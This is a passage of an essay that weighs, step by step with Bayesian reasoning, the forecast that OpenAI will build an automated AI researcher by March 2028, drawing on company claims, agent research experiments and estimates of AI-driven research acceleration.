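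Kokotajlo's revision in April shows how a forecasting model can depend on personal judgement. He lowered the horizon needed for an Automated Coder because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Someone who dismisses the whole forecast because it sounds absurd is also relying on an impression, though Kokotajlo's may well be better informed. He also said exactly which number his impression changed, so a reader who distrusts it can put the three years back.

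## One forecast weighed step by step: an automated AI researcher by March 2028

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This target is a good case for applying the Sagan standard, track records and Sinclair's razor together, because the date is close and OpenAI has published a fair amount about its progress.

### What OpenAI has claimed

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), posted on 6 September, describes the target as an AI researcher that can work under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment (getting AI to do what people intend). The post doesn't include a test of whether the company has succeeded. Fortune (2026) took the target to mean a system that could set its own research questions, which is more than working under supervision requires.

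OpenAI defined its intermediate goal more clearly. By September 2026, it wanted an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI now says it has reached this goal, based on its own measurements.

A goal is also different from a forecast. When OpenAI announced both dates in October 2025, Altman said "we think it is plausible", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. The Information reported the same dates, from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, as a "very specific prediction". The dates are specific, but Altman's "plausible" could mean 20% or 80%. Companies also often set goals they expect to miss, because a hard deadline makes people hurry.

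In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark puts the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. We can't apply his estimate to OpenAI's target, which is less demanding but due nine months earlier.

We need a claim that could turn out false before we can calculate anything. Let *H* be the claim that by the end of March 2028 OpenAI has a system that can take a broad question about AI, decide how to approach it, and within weeks produce work that the company's researchers would accept from a good colleague. People may supervise the system but may not step in when it gets stuck. *H* is stricter than OpenAI's wording and looser than Fortune's. OpenAI might announce success even if *H* is false, so someone can doubt *H* and still expect the announcement.

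### Strangeness and the prior

*H* breaks a familiar pattern, since people have always decided how to tackle open scientific questions, but it doesn't conflict with the kind of deep regularity that matters in Arbital's test. Its detail is a more serious problem, because it specifies one company and a date only fifteen months away. It could fail without anyone needing to revise their picture of the world, since computing power might run short, agents might still lack judgement, or a government might stop the work.

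Davidson's method, counting calendar years and using a first-year chance of 1 in 300, gives a 0.3% probability of AGI in the fifteen months from the end of 2026. With his optimistic first-year chance of 1 in 50 and fast growth in research effort, the probability is 1.4%. An automated AI researcher should be easier than AGI because it has to do only one job, and the people building it know that job well. A sceptical reader might therefore start at 0.5% and a receptive one at 5%. A much higher prior would be hard to defend without using what we know about current models, which has to come in later as evidence.

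### How far to trust OpenAI's measurements

OpenAI reports that by mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. These figures measure how much work people hand to agents. An agent that spends eight hours on a bad idea adds a full workday to the total. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that 3.1 isn't the number of researchers the agents could replace.

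OpenAI has a stake in appearing to be on schedule, but the post also includes details that are awkward for the company. Over the previous six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Very little of what agents wrote was high-level planning, though that share is hard to interpret because choosing a research direction can take one sentence while coding it takes thousands of lines. But OpenAI also says that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and it expects overall progress to be slower than the growth in agent use.

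OpenAI's earlier goals have had mixed results. In 2016 it set out to build a household robot and an agent with a useful command of language. It later disbanded its robotics team, while its language models became famous. The closest precedent is from July 2023, when OpenAI announced that it would build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, as part of a plan to solve the main problems of controlling superintelligence within four years. It dissolved the team responsible in May 2024, after both team leaders had left. OpenAI met its research intern goal on time, but by a test that it chose and graded itself. These cases are too few and too different to yield a success rate, but they show that OpenAI sometimes abandons an ambitious goal long before the deadline.

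The intern announcement is some evidence for *H*, but OpenAI's stake in it removes much of its value. As an illustration, suppose OpenAI would make the announcement with probability 0.95 if *H* were going to come true and 0.75 if it weren't, a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. An independent auditor with the same data might declare the goal met with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.45, a ratio of 2. The announcement and the record of meeting the intern deadline are the same piece of evidence, so they get a single ratio.

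### Two rejected papers

Outsiders have tested agents on unpublished research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about ways to detect when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike its training data. For each question, the agent had six days and $3,000 to spend on running the model, plus credits for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference submissions, on a scale from 1 to 6. They rejected both, giving the agent's persona paper a 2 and the other a 1.

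The agent did all the engineering without help. It surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although 9 of 11 collaborators had predicted that it would get stuck on errors it couldn't fix. Its judgement was far worse. It planned 42 hours of exploration on the persona question but committed to a method after 5. When AI reviewers found basic flaws in its drafts, it added caveats instead of rethinking the research. It finished both projects with more than half of its model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in nearly all the same ways.

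Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kapoor and Narayanan, who have a stake in AI being a normal technology, worked on the study. Anyone who suspects bias can read the expert reviews, which the team released along with the agent's logs for the persona paper.

The rejections are also weaker evidence against *H* than they may seem, because most people expected them. Before the experiment, twelve of the study's coauthors gave a median 30% chance that the agent would earn at least a weak acceptance. Suppose a reader gives *H* a 20% chance. He thinks a 2026 agent would fail with probability 0.5 if *H* were going to come true and 0.75 if it weren't. Overall he expects failure with probability

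$$0.2\times0.5+0.8\times0.75=0.7$$

which matches the coauthors' 30% chance of success. Failure then has an illustrative likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.75, or two-thirds. A system that is due in 2028 doesn't have to work in 2026.

It is also unclear how much of AI research is as open-ended as the questions in this experiment. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where models have improved very quickly. He argues that in both fields developers can check answers and let models practise thousands of times. If most progress comes from trying many small changes and keeping those that raise a score, agents could do a great deal without good judgement about which questions to pursue. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of the work at leading companies consists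 of such trial and error.

Their experiment also gives slight evidence that developers could train judgement. The agent's AI reviewer raised many of the same objections as the human experts and never accepted a draft. Agents could practise against a reviewer that reliably told good research from bad. But both papers were poor, so this reviewer may reject good research too.

### Is AI research speeding itself up?

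AI that helps with research could shorten the wait for its own successor. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong this feedback would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without more researchers or computing power. Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help people find better algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if

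$$r\times e\times c>1$$

Each letter is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%. *r* is the response of algorithmic progress to research effort, *e* the response of research effort to AI capabilities, and *c* the response of capabilities to better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues put *r* at roughly 1 and *c* at 6.5, so *e* has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. On their scale, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, must therefore raise research productivity by about 15%.

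Cunningham and colleagues then roughly estimate how much each point actually raised productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Anthropic's models did in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Anthropic staff have reported a fourfold gain in productivity from using Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% per point, since the sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09. The researchers think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, so the true figure is probably lower still.

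But 9% is an average, and it would be the same if the gain per point had climbed steadily from 3% to 15%, which would put the newest model at the threshold already. Cunningham and colleagues also believe the effect is growing. In a note for METR (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Naam (2026) is more doubtful in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. He calculates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong as it is to sustain itself, while Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply a factor of about 1.7. Naam credits their paper for the model behind his chart of the loop's strength, so the two estimates are not independent. The gap between them mostly shows how much the estimates depend on inputs that AI companies haven't published.

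None of this settles *H*, because OpenAI could build an automated researcher through steady progress. That researcher might not speed up research if the company had run out of computing power for experiments. A strong feedback loop matters to *H* mainly because it would bring the date forward.

METR's finding that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to is more direct evidence of a speed-up. Noahpinion notes that METR relied on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities, while the public index has risen quickly but steadily. The finding also concerns a different company. METR needs the companies' cooperation to do such work. It also helped fund Cunningham and colleagues' paper and employs two of its authors, so the finding and the paper aren't entirely independent evidence.

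Anthropic also has some evidence about judgement, from comparing its models with its own researchers at making research decisions. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. This gives the forecast some support, but Anthropic has a stake in the result. Choosing the next step in a project that people have already designed is also easier than designing the project. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that AI can't yet develop its own successor.

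### Two readers do the sum

The table combines all this for a sceptical and a receptive reader. Its priors and likelihood ratios are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Each ratio is meant to take account of the rows above it.

| Input | Sceptical reader | Receptive reader |
|---|---|---|
| Prior for *H* | 0.5% (1 to 199) | 5% (1 to 19) |
| How capable AI has become | 4 | 10 |
| OpenAI's announcement about the intern | 1.1 | 1.3 |
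| Faster progress at Anthropic | 1.5 | 3 |
| Agents' poor research judgement | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| All four ratios multiplied | 2.2 | 26 |
| Probability of *H* | 1.1% | 58% |

The first ratio is large because the priors don't include any evidence from what AI has learned to do since 1956. If *H* is true, AI would almost certainly be about as capable by now as it is, say with 90% probability. If *H* is false, the sceptic gives AI a 22% chance of having got this far, and the receptive reader gives it 9%. This row includes METR's time-horizon trend and the benchmark results, which largely measure the same progress.

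The last ratio covers the two rejected papers, the frequent interventions at OpenAI and Naam's finding that the tasks OpenAI's agents can complete have lengthened more slowly than forecasters expected. This evidence overlaps heavily, since an agent with poor judgement will need people to intervene and will struggle with long tasks. The sceptic gives it more weight because she thinks poor judgement is hard to fix, while the receptive reader expects ordinary training to fix most of it.

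The prior affects the answer more than any other input. If the sceptic adopted the receptive reader's prior and kept her own ratios, she would arrive at 10%. If he adopted her prior and kept his own ratios, he would fall from 58% to 12%. Swapping the priors changes the odds by a factor of more than 10, while swapping any one of the ratios changes them by a factor of 2.5 at most. These results depend on the invented numbers. The first ratio would matter much more for a sceptic who thought AI would probably have become this capable whether or not *H* was true.

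Counting the same evidence twice can distort a forecast as much as a bad prior. If the receptive reader also counted the AI Futures Project's November forecast and Clark's prediction, with a ratio of 3 for each, he would reach 92%. But the forecast is based largely on the METR report he has already used, and Clark is judging much the same progress from inside Anthropic. If the sceptic gave the rejected papers, OpenAI's interventions and Naam's comparison a ratio of one-third each, she would end at 0.1%, but she would have counted the same weakness three times.

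The receptive reader also has to allow for a deliberate slowdown, because *H* makes no exception for one. If he sees a 20% chance that OpenAI or a government will delay the work beyond March 2028, his 58% falls to 46%. Partial restrictions might not be enough to cause such a delay. In August, OpenAI confined its Astra model to more secure research environments because of the model's possible hacking abilities. In the training work that OpenAI analysed, computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59% the following week, but the total hardly changed because researchers shifted much of their work to other models.

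### What should change their minds before March 2028

The most useful result would come from a larger version of the experiment with unpublished papers. Kirgis and colleagues plan to use more papers and newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. Suppose that by the middle of 2027 agents were earning acceptances on ten of twenty new questions. If that were ten times as likely with *H* true as with *H* false, the sceptic's probability would rise from 1.1% to 10% and the receptive reader's from 58% to 93%. If the original authors instead rejected all twenty papers, and that were seven times as likely with *H* false as with *H* true, the receptive reader's probability would fall to 16% and the sceptic's to about 0.2%.

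OpenAI could help by publishing its intervention rate again. If people still had to step in during half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks at the end of 2027, it would be hard to believe that the same agents could run a project for weeks three months later. A fall to one task in twenty would count in favour of *H*, especially if the lower rate also held for tasks lasting several days and outsiders could check how OpenAI classified the tasks.

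Cunningham and colleagues list other figures that companies could release, such as what share of technical advances comes from AI, how fast algorithms are improving, and how much of the research budget is spent on running agents. They would also like a randomized trial of how much a better model increases researchers' productivity. A clear upward bend in the public capabilities index would matter too, because every company's models contribute to it and no single company controls the measurement.

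An early announcement from OpenAI that it had built its automated researcher should move both readers less. Suppose the company would announce this with probability 0.95 if the system met the standard in *H* and 0.4 if it didn't, perhaps because it had chosen an easier test. The ratio of about 2.4 would raise the receptive reader's probability from 58% to 76% and the sceptic's from 1.1% to 2.6%. To convince the sceptic, OpenAI would have to let outsiders choose the research questions and grade the answers.
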